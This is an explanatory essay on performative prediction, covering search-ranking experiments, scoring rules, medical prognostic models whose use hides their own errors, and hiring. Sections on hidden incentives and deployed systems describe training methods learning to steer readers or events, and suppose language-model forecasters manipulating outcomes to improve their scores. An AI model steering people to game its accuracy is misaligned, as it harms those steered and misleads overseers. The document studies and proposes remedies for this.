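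Training on historical records lowers only the first part, so it gives no direct reward for steering. Companies also run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a model. These tests compare the totals. An A/B test would have helped the analyst in the last section, who rejected the better of two models because she tested both on data collected under the current model. But an A/B test scored on accuracy would also favour the coin-tossing platform over a competitor that had reduced its error to 0.20 through learning alone.

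A model can do good by changing people's behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When a driver brakes in time, the predicted crash doesn't happen, and a simple accuracy score would count the warning as a false alarm.

### How far a platform can move people

A firm with little influence over people has little to gain from steering them. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change that it could cause in its participants' data through any action available to it:

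P = max over actions f of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

In this formula, z(u) is a participant's current data, such as the minutes she spends watching football, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the distance between the two, and E averages over randomness. Suppose the most influential redesign a platform could choose would make half its viewers watch 10 minutes more and the other half 10 minutes less. The platform's performative power is then 10 minutes, even though total viewing would stay the same.

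A regulator can use this measure without defining the firm's market or knowing the firm's goals. She also does not need to find the most influential action, because the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on P.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that performative power, P, limits the gain from steering. Suppose the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in a participant's data. Deploying a model can then raise or lower its average loss by at most LP from its value on current data. The model that looks best on current data may therefore turn out up to LP worse than it looked, and a rejected model might have turned out up to LP better, so a firm that ignores steering gives up at most 2LP. In their theoretical model of a market, a monopoly had the most power, personalised decisions increased a firm's power, and competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes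 could reduce that power to zero.

An antitrust case prompted researchers to measure this power. In 2017 the European Commission fined Alphabet €2.42 billion for favouring Google's comparison shopping service in its search results, a decision that the EU's Court of Justice upheld in 2024. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the arrangement of results affects what people click. The researchers built a browser extension, Powermeter, that randomly showed either the normal page or one of six altered versions for each new Google search. Some versions swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Altering the page before it appeared took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice.

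Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. As part of the cleaning, the researchers dropped each person's first four days in case they behaved differently while still conscious of the study. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google and the rest on Bing.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place but only 24% when it swapped places with the second result, a 44% drop. Moving it down two places reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points. On searches where Google normally displayed a shopping box, the combination of advertisements, the box and a one-place demotion reduced the top result's clicks by 66% compared with having none of the three.

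In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. An engineer who checked only whether people clicked the top result most would have approved all of these rankings. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there, so the ranking did contain information about relevance. The random swaps showed both effects.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they trusted, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. But the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result was moved down two places. The experiment shows that a search engine can steer clicks, but it did not test whether Google does so to make them easier to predict.

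### Training methods that exploit their own effects

A model can end up steering people even if no programmer intended it. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive to change the data exists whenever doing so would improve performance, but that it stays hidden if the training method does not respond to it. They built two small tests to find out which training methods respond to this incentive.

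In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The intended answer is zero for both. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but it removes all the error on the next step's first number. Over many steps, this lowers the total error if the first number's variance is large enough.

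Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never exploited this, but population-based training often did. It trains many copies of a program at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, while varying settings such as how fast each copy learns. A copy that happens to predict above 0.5 tends to have a lower error at the next comparison, so the method duplicates it. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made such failures more common.

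The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training again produced a lot of cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from past rewards, doesn't compare or duplicate programs, but in three of five runs it also produced programs that cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Because the program tended to repeat itself, most of its cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves, so the estimated value of cooperating included rewards that came from the previous move.

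Krueger and colleagues then tried a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that a program that changes its surroundings leaves the benefit to the next one. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. However, with ten programs and very frequent comparisons, as many as 20% of moves were still cooperative.

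It did not work in their third experiment, a simulated news site. There, showing people an article increased their interest in that type of article, and people came back more often if the top article interested them. The model was trained only to predict clicks accurately. Over 20 trials, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience. Population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did only among models that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level it changed them less.

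The simulation shows that a team could switch training methods and see its model score higher on the same measure of accuracy, partly because the model was now changing its audience more. The simulation can't be used to estimate how much real articles change real readers, because the programmers built these reader effects into it.

### When honest forecasts stop scoring best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which may determine a forecaster's pay or guide a model's training. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she really believes. Squared error, known in forecasting as the Brier score, has this property. If she reports p and the event has probability q, her expected error has the same two parts as in the last section's biased-coin example, the event's own randomness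 and the square of her miscalibration:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Normally she can change only the second part, so she does best by setting p equal to q. But if her report influences the event, she can also reduce the first part by making the outcome more certain.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that uses an AI system to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast, so a published forecast of p leads to a run with probability

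f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true in the sense that each produces exactly the probability it states.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The 60% and 90% forecasts are equally honest, but the second has less than half the expected error. If these were the only two choices, a newspaper that cared only about its score would publish the 90% forecast, even though it makes a run more likely. The 10% forecast would score just as well as the 90% one, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the forecast that probably saves the bank. The newspaper would get the best score by announcing that a run is certain. This is an exaggeration, but it adds little error because the announcement makes a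 run so predictable.

A different scoring rule would not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under any strictly proper rule, a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between two others scores worse than at least one of them, so no such rule could make 60% the best of the three. They also proved that every strictly proper rule sometimes gives a false forecast a better score than the only self-fulfilling one. In 948 randomly generated problems with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. Overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7 gives a distance of about 0.10.

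For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows the limit of the forecaster's influence can make this dishonesty as small as she likes, but only by using a rule under which mistakes matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, the designer cannot make the dishonesty arbitrarily small. Chan's earlier *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discouraged it in a more specific model of yes-or-no forecasts.

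Retraining avoids rewarding the more extreme forecast because it treats the latest outcomes as fixed when it chooses the next forecast. In the bank example, it would move a forecast of 50% towards 10% and a forecast of 70% towards 90%, so the bank's fate would depend on the initial forecast.

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under each action that people might take in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through those actions and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. However, the forecaster may now want to influence which action people take. Suppose a manager must choose between two projects, the first with a 50% chance of success and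 the second with a 25% chance (numbers from Othman and Sandholm, 2010), and picks whichever her adviser rates more highly. An honest adviser has an expected squared error of 0.25. If he instead gives the first project a 20% chance, she chooses the second, which halves her chance of success but lowers his expected error to 0.1875. His forecast for the second project is correct, and nobody ever tests the false one.

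Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. They suggest scoring only the second part of the error, (p − q)², and estimating q from several cases that follow the same forecast. The adviser would then neither gain nor lose by lying. In the bank example, all three self-fulfilling forecasts would have an error of zero, and the announcement of a certain run would have an error of about 0.003. This method removes the reward for making the world more predictable, but it still gives the newspaper no reason to choose 10% over 90%. It also needs repeated cases, which may be hard to find for a bank run.

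*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes hiring two advisers and paying each according to how far he outperforms the other. Persuading the manager to choose the more predictable project makes prediction easier for both advisers, so neither gains. If one adviser gives the first project 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, a manager who acts on the higher figure will still choose it, and the adviser who said 20% will lose by 0.09 on average. In Hudson's toy experiments, this competition kept models from learning to manipulate and could remove manipulation they had already learned.

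### Evidence from deployed systems

The search experiment involved real people and a real search engine, but the researchers chose the layouts at random and did not train a model to exploit the effect. The studies in which training did exploit such effects used simulated worlds. In 2025, Perdomo proved theorems, and Boeken and colleagues added experiments on synthetic data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, notes that firms with high performative power can steer people towards more profitable outcomes, but this is a claim about what firms are able to do, and the goal is profit rather than accuracy. None of these studies documents a deployed recommender or language-model forecaster steering people to improve its accuracy.

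That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. If a recommender did steer its users in this way, its engineers might see only rising accuracy. An outside researcher could measure the effect on users, as Powermeter did, but would also need to know how the company trained the model and chose between its versions.

Hudson describes several ways a language model could come to steer. It might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or it might learn from historical data to aim for accuracy and then apply that aim where its predictions affect events. Competition between models could also favour those that steer, even if nobody trained them to. A developer who tests a forecaster only on questions that are already settled gives it no credit for influencing events. If she instead keeps whichever version scores best on open questions, and people who read its forecasts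 can affect the answers, she may select for influence as well as knowledge.

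## Decisions that change the outcome: medical prognosis

When doctors act on a prognosis, they can change whether it comes true. Hospitals use prognostic models to estimate a patient's chance of some outcome, such as surviving for a year or having a heart attack, and doctors use the estimates to decide whom to treat. If they treat the patients at highest risk, as with cholesterol-lowering drugs, effective treatment tends to make the prediction wrong. Other treatments are scarce or hard on the patient, and doctors may keep them for people who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors treating small cell lung cancer use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect treatment to be futile. If treatment would have helped, these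 patients do worse because of the forecast, which then looks accurate.

### A harmful model with a rising score

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, for whom the side effects seem justifiable. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and leaves only those who don't benefit on the treatment.

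In a hypothetical example, half the centre's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive for six months, and the model predicts exactly these figures. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a predicted survival above 60%. Without it, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%.

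| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average squared error | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Under the new policy, 150 more of every 1,000 patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from a poor 0.60 to a respectable 0.75. Among survivors, the share with slow-growing tumours rises from 58% to 78%, and among those who die, the share with fast-growing tumours rises from 63% to 73%. Both changes make the model better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who die.

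The extra deaths don't change the average squared error either. The model still predicts 50% for every patient with a fast-growing tumour, and that prediction has a squared error of 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies.

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier version of the example, in which a model for advanced lung cancer undergoes the usual tests. A prospective validation compares its predictions with outcomes in new patients. The model would pass if doctors were still treating everyone, because nothing would have changed since the original data were collected. It would also pass if doctors were already using it to decide whom to treat, because patients with fast-growing tumours would then die even sooner. It would also satisfy the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for such models, which allows models to leave out the treatment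 that patients received. But the model estimates what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they always have, so doctors who use its estimates to change treatment break the condition on which those estimates depend.

### Reading a change in AUC

The 2025 paper works out when a model can be harmful yet appear successful. It uses a simplified setting in which the treatment, the outcome Y and the patient's feature X each have two possible values. Its main assumptions are that doctors treated either everyone or no one before deployment, that afterwards they treat only one of the two X groups, the one whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

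Write π₀ for the old treatment policy and π_f for the policy based on the model f. The model, with its threshold, is self-fulfilling in the paper's sense if

AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)

If the outcome is desirable, such as survival, the model is harmful to the group with X = x when

P_f(Y = 1 | x) < P₀(Y = 1 | x)

where P₀ and P_f are probabilities under the old and new policies. For an undesirable outcome, the second inequality is reversed. The first definition concerns a model's score in a whole population, whereas King and Mertens's concerns what caused a particular outcome. A model whose deployment affects nobody keeps its old AUC, so it counts as self-fulfilling here, though no prediction has fulfilled itself.

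Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if the treatment never makes the outcome less likely in either group, and no group's outcome is certain, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC must fall. Deployment is harmful if the new policy takes a beneficial treatment away from a group or gives it a damaging one. So if a hospital used to give everyone a treatment that improves everyone's survival, and now withholds it from patients with a poor prognosis, the model is always harmful and its AUC always rises. None of these conditions depends on how accurate the model was on historical data.

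Only one group's treatment changes, so someone who knows the old policy can work backwards from the AUC to what happened to that group.

| Predicted outcome | Treated before | Change in treatment | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Everyone | Patients with a poor prognosis lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Desirable | No one | Patients with a good prognosis gain it | Benefit | Harm |
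| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Low-risk patients lose it | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable | No one | High-risk patients gain it | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row. Patients with a good prognosis get the same treatment as before and survive at the same rate, so the AUC can rise only if the others do worse. In the last row, which covers much of preventive medicine, a successful drug makes high-risk patients' outcomes more like everyone else's, so the AUC falls.

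To test whether the problem requires extreme treatment effects, the researchers calculated the AUC before and after deployment for many combinations of treatment effect and patient risk. They found harmful models without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. They also found harmful models where the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case in which the theorem offers no guarantee either way. The calculations don't estimate how many hospitals have this problem.

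Hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and real models use many features, so the table may give the wrong answer when its assumptions don't hold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging, after the fact, whether a model that a hospital deployed without proper evaluation did harm. For a new model, they want a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to it.

The definition of harm also needs care when a treatment is scarce, because it compares the new policy with the old one. In a pandemic, a hospital may no longer have enough ventilators to treat everyone. If ventilators help every patient, any way of rationing them is harmful by this definition, so the useful comparison is with other ways of rationing. The radiotherapy centre's policy does badly by that comparison too. In the example, patients with slow-growing tumours gain nothing from radiotherapy, so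 the centre could have withheld it from them instead, sparing just as many people the side effects without reducing survival.

### What calibration shows, and how an update hides it

A calibration check would at first show that the radiotherapy model is miscalibrated, because it predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20% do. An analyst might suspect the reason if they knew that treatment had changed. Otherwise they would conclude that the model overestimated survival for these patients, and the standard remedy is to update it.

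The updated model predicts 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours. It is perfectly calibrated, its AUC is still 0.75, and its average squared error has dropped from 0.23 to 0.185. By all three measures it is at least as good as the original model ever was. But 20% is further below the centre's 60% threshold than 50% was, so these patients still get no radiotherapy. The model has become performatively stable, and since the centre no longer treats any of these patients, its new records contain no evidence that treatment would help them.

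Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar spiral with a hypothetical model for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, a shortfall possibly smaller than the error in the estimate. These patients don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model gives such patients a 0% chance. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save many of them, but the hospital would never find out from its own patients because it would permanently exclude them from the treatment.

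If the analyst had found good calibration both before and after deployment, this would have suggested that the model had not changed outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated at both times only if each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different treatment that makes no difference to the outcome. The threshold separates the two groups, so the model must give them different predictions. If it is calibrated on the old data, its prediction for each group equals that group's old outcome rate. If it is also calibrated on the new data, the same prediction equals the new rate. So neither rate has changed, and where the treatment did change, the change had no effect on the outcome.

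They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. This is right about the outcome the model predicts, but patients also care about other things. Suppose the radiotherapy centre had withheld treatment from the patients with slow-growing tumours to spare them the side effects. Half the patients would have avoided those effects, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated.

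The theorem also weakens when a model gives the same prediction to different kinds of patient. Say a model predicts 50% survival for both frail and robust patients, and doctors stop treating them all. The treatment was harming frail patients, so 60% of them now survive, compared with 40% of robust patients. If the two groups are the same size, the 50% prediction is still calibrated, although the policy has changed who lives. Average survival cannot have changed, however, if the mix of patients is the same, because the average prediction of a model calibrated both before and after the change equals average survival each time.

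These results raise doubts about how hospitals and regulators approve models. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI after deployment, notes that developers most often justify a system by testing it on retrospective data and reporting a few measures such as discrimination and calibration. American and European medicines regulators ask for monitoring after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the regulators' guidance concentrates on predictive performance. A monitoring team that followed it might approve of the radiotherapy centre's AUC and ask the centre to fix the model's calibration.

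### Models that fail because they succeed

A model can also appear inaccurate because it was useful. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warned that when doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes in later data. If they prevent a death that the model predicted, that prediction is counted as wrong.

Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns that patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a warning give fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model assigns a 40% risk to 200 patients and a 5% risk to another 800. If nobody acted, 80 patients in the first group and 40 in the second would develop low blood pressure. Prompt treatment reduces the risk in the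 first group to 10%, so only 20 of them develop it.

| | Nobody acts on warnings | Doctors act on warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low blood pressure | 120 | 60 |
| Share of them the model had flagged | 67% | 33% |
| Rate among flagged patients (predicted 40%) | 40% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The model has halved the number of emergencies, but its AUC and calibration have got worse. If the treatment had reduced the risk among flagged patients further, to 5%, the AUC would have been 0.50, the same as random guessing. A hospital that switched the model off because of its poor score would go back to 120 emergencies.

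Retraining could have the same result. A model fitted to the new data predicts a 10% risk for the first group. If the alarm sounds only above 20%, it stops sounding for these patients, doctors stop giving them early treatment, and the emergencies return. The next retraining would restore the 40% prediction and the alarm, much as the school's tutoring rule kept reversing its own predictions.

These figures make it harder to interpret a disappointing result from a real hospital. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, in use at hundreds of American hospitals, had an AUC of 0.63 at a large academic centre and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. The invented model also misses two-thirds of cases when it is working well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC like this one may mean that a model transfers badly to new patients, or that it has helped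 those at highest risk. To tell which, one would need to know whether doctors saw the alerts and what they did about them. The Epic model also raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations, which burdens staff whichever explanation is right.

The effect can spread between models. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission to intensive care. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports that using such models could impair their own later performance and that of other models. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that adjusting care in response to predictions alters the baseline on which the models were trained. A team running a kidney model might therefore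 look for a fault in it when its performance had dropped because another team had succeeded in preventing deaths. The cause of a change might also be unrelated to models. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily disabled them.

Lenert and colleagues proposed modelling the treatments together with the outcome. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, replied that this isn't enough, because the model must be built to answer "what if" questions. For a warning system, the question is what will happen to this patient if nobody intervenes. In the sepsis example, the answer for the first group stays 40% however well the treatment works. Doctors could then compare this risk with the predicted risk under each treatment they might give.

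Sperrin and colleagues call this a "treatment-naïve" prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues use the same term for nearly the opposite, a model that ignores treatment altogether. Such a model learns from whatever mixture of care patients happened to receive. If doctors have long given an effective drug to the patients who looked most ill, those patients will have done fairly well, and the model may class similar new patients as low-risk. A doctor who relied on that prediction might withhold the drug. The problem can therefore exist before anyone deploys a model, and van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models come from data in which some patients had already received the treatment in question.

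Estimating a patient's risk without treatment is harder than ordinary prediction. Once doctors treat every flagged patient, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so the analyst can no longer check a predicted risk of 40% simply by comparing it with outcomes. She needs either randomised treatment or records of everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Without either, her attempt to correct a detectable error may introduce one that she can't detect.

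### Why mistaken prognoses stay hidden

The most serious examples of missing feedback concern life support after cardiac arrest. When the heart stops, the brain is cut off from oxygen, and many resuscitated patients remain in a coma. Doctors use several tests to estimate the damage. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, which is the main cause of death in these patients after the first 24 hours.

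*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of error in prognostic tests. If a test wrongly indicates a good outcome, doctors continue treatment and see the error for themselves, sometimes in a patient who survives with a quality of life that neither the patient nor the family would have accepted. If it wrongly indicates a poor outcome and doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies as predicted, so the error stays hidden. Doctors therefore remember distressing cases in which they did too much, but don't know of any in which they did too little. Mertens and colleagues worry that this may make prognoses steadily more pessimistic.

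The hidden mistakes also affect the search for better tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 comatose patients would recover if treatment continued. An established test correctly identifies the 60 who would not, but wrongly predicts that 4 of the 40 won't recover either. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 64, and they die. Meanwhile, researchers have been running a new test on the same patients without telling the doctors its results. The new test classifies all 100 patients correctly, but 4 of the 40 it expected to recover have died, so it appears to have made four mistakes. The established test matches the recorded outcome in all 100 cases, so researchers who compared the two fairly and carefully would recommend keeping the worse one.

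Keeping new results from the doctors at least prevents the results from affecting treatment, but researchers often don't do this. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 prognostic studies reported that the treating doctors were unaware of the results. Withholding results can also conflict with good care. For example, the electrodes that record brain activity for a new prognostic test can detect seizures, which doctors would want to treat.

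A third distortion begins once a new test enters routine use. Hospitals accumulate thousands of recordings of brain activity, each paired with an outcome, that can be used to train an algorithm. If doctors withdrew support whenever the test was unfavourable, the algorithm learns to reproduce their past judgements, including the wrong ones, and appears accurate when checked against those records.

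Doctors could expose false predictions directly by continuing to treat patients with a poor prognosis and seeing who recovers. But if the prognosis is right, this leaves the patient with the outcome the family hoped to avoid. Mertens and colleagues accept that good care may require doctors to act on a prediction even though doing so destroys the evidence needed to test it. Researchers have therefore looked for less direct ways to estimate what would have happened with continued treatment.

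### What might have happened to patients who died

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge patients' potential for recovery. The researchers used records of 2,391 patients treated for coma after cardiac arrest at a centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have held back some treatments.

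Thirty-eight international experts reviewed the cases in panels of three or four, spending a total of more than 1,000 hours. They saw brain scans and recordings and could ask for further details from the medical record. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and survived to discharge if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert on the panel | Every expert on the panel |
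|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The figure of 63.8% is easy to misread because it depends on the most optimistic member of each panel, and because a patient with a 1% chance of recovery would still have died or remained unresponsive 99 times out of 100. The table allows a rough estimate of how many more patients might have recovered without the withdrawals and other limits on treatment. If every expert's estimate was at the bottom of its range, continued treatment would have saved about 6 of the 1,431 patients according to the most pessimistic expert on each panel, and about 37 according to the most optimistic. Both numbers are minimums, since many estimates will have been higher than the bottom of the range.

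The experts may have been too pessimistic, because they knew the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where mistaken withdrawals of treatment go undetected. They did recognise recoverable patients. When the researchers included 30 cases with good outcomes without revealing the results, the experts' median estimate of the chance of recovery was above 50%. They also gave consistent answers when they reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and nobody can check the estimates for the patients who died. In nearly half the cases, members of the same panel disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was at least 1%.

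The timing of the withdrawals is more troubling than the headline figure. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the arrest, yet a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. Some of these patients may have shown promising signs earlier, so the figures don't prove that doctors gave up too soon on any particular patient. They do show that not waking within three days was weak evidence that a patient never would.

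Elmer and colleagues also calculated the range of rates of good outcomes that would be consistent with the raw records. The rate would be 26% if every patient with an uncertain outcome would have done badly, and 86% if all of them would have recovered. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling out any rate in between requires some judgement about patients whose outcomes nobody saw.

### What happened to patients who stayed on life support

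In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. They excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. Of the remaining 101 patients whose outcome after a year was known, 33 were at most moderately disabled and 68 were severely disabled or dead.

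The researchers examined four unfavourable markers: absent eye reflexes, severely abnormal brain activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG), no brain response to stimulation of a nerve at the wrist, and a high blood level of a protein released by damaged nerve cells. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later recovered had absent reflexes, and 2 of 19 had a severely abnormal EEG. When the researchers used the latest results within two weeks, the reflex test gave the only false positive. The nerve and blood tests gave none at either time, but they also missed most of the patients who did badly.

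Combining the markers improved the forecast. Within two weeks, 16 patients had two or more unfavourable markers, and none of them recovered. In the first week, 15 patients had two or more, and the one who recovered had none by the second week. The results suggest that doctors should wait, repeat the tests and distrust any single marker, as current guidelines already advise. Bedside scores of the patients' responsiveness also supported waiting and retesting. The first score did little to predict the eventual outcome, but the best score over two weeks improved the forecast.

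Sixteen patients is a small sample for deciding when to withdraw life support. If 20% of such patients could recover, a sample of 16 would still contain no recoveries about 3% of the time. Goetze and colleagues note that a South Korean registry and an Italian study, conducted where withdrawal was rare or did not occur, also found no false positives for any recommended pair of markers. The agreement among these studies is stronger evidence than the German sample alone.

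The design did not remove the loop entirely. Doctors and families knew the test results, which could have influenced how aggressively doctors treated complications. Treatment could also be limited after the fourth week, and the researchers did not systematically record why patients died. Some of the 43 deaths may therefore have resulted from decisions based on the prognosis.

Goetze and colleagues also examined the 39 patients they had excluded. These patients' markers were as bad as those of the patients who did badly on continued treatment, or worse. The wrist-nerve response was absent in 48% of the excluded patients, compared with 7% of those with poor outcomes on continued treatment. A model fitted to 74 of the patients who stayed on life support predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data. If doctors had been giving up on people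 who could recover, one might expect some of the excluded patients to resemble those who did recover.

This is only partly reassuring. If bad markers lead doctors to withdraw life support, the patients who lose it will have bad markers whether or not those markers predict outcomes correctly. The comparison is informative only to the extent that the markers mean the same thing in both groups, and the continued-care group had few patients with the worst results. For example, only three had an absent nerve response in the second week. The researchers believe other considerations, such as the patient's wishes and other illnesses, mostly determined who lost life support. That would make the two groups easier to compare, but the excluded patients had much worse markers, which suggests that prognosis mattered too.

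The German and American findings are compatible. The German study found two or more bad markers reliable after two weeks, whereas half the neurological withdrawals in Pittsburgh came within just over three days. The studies also define a good outcome differently. Patients who were conscious but dependent on others counted as successes in Pittsburgh but could count as poor outcomes in Germany. A test with no false positives in the German study may therefore still have predicted a poor outcome for people who would have regained consciousness.

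Most of the uncertainty concerns patients whose tests don't clearly indicate a good or bad outcome. In the German study, fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly had two or more unfavourable markers within two weeks. Among 53 patients with no unfavourable markers in the first week, 24 recovered and 29 did not. Doctors sometimes limit treatment in such cases too. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes a cohort in which doctors did so early for about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis.

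In the German data, 33 patients had at least one unfavourable marker in the first week, and 6 of them later recovered. If doctors had withdrawn life support from all 33, the hospital's records would have shown a poor prognosis and a death for every one of them.

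## Decisions that determine which cases are seen: hiring, lending and bail

A firm that rejects a job applicant usually learns nothing more about her, whereas a hospital at least records what happens to a patient after doctors withdraw life support. The firm's managers have to judge their choices by the people they hired, who may have done well for reasons unrelated to how the firm chose them.

In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarised their 1978 model of why people stay confident in judgements that predict outcomes poorly or not at all. People seldom find out how the cases they rejected would have turned out, and the cases they accepted can turn out well simply because most candidates were good or because acceptance itself helped them.

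### A hiring method that does nothing

Suppose a firm hires 200 of 1,000 applicants. Its interviewers choose effectively at random, though they believe they can spot talent. Without training, 70% of all applicants would succeed in the job. The firm trains the people it hires, which raises their success rate to 80%.

| | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hired (200) | 160 | 40 |
| Rejected (800) | ? | ? |

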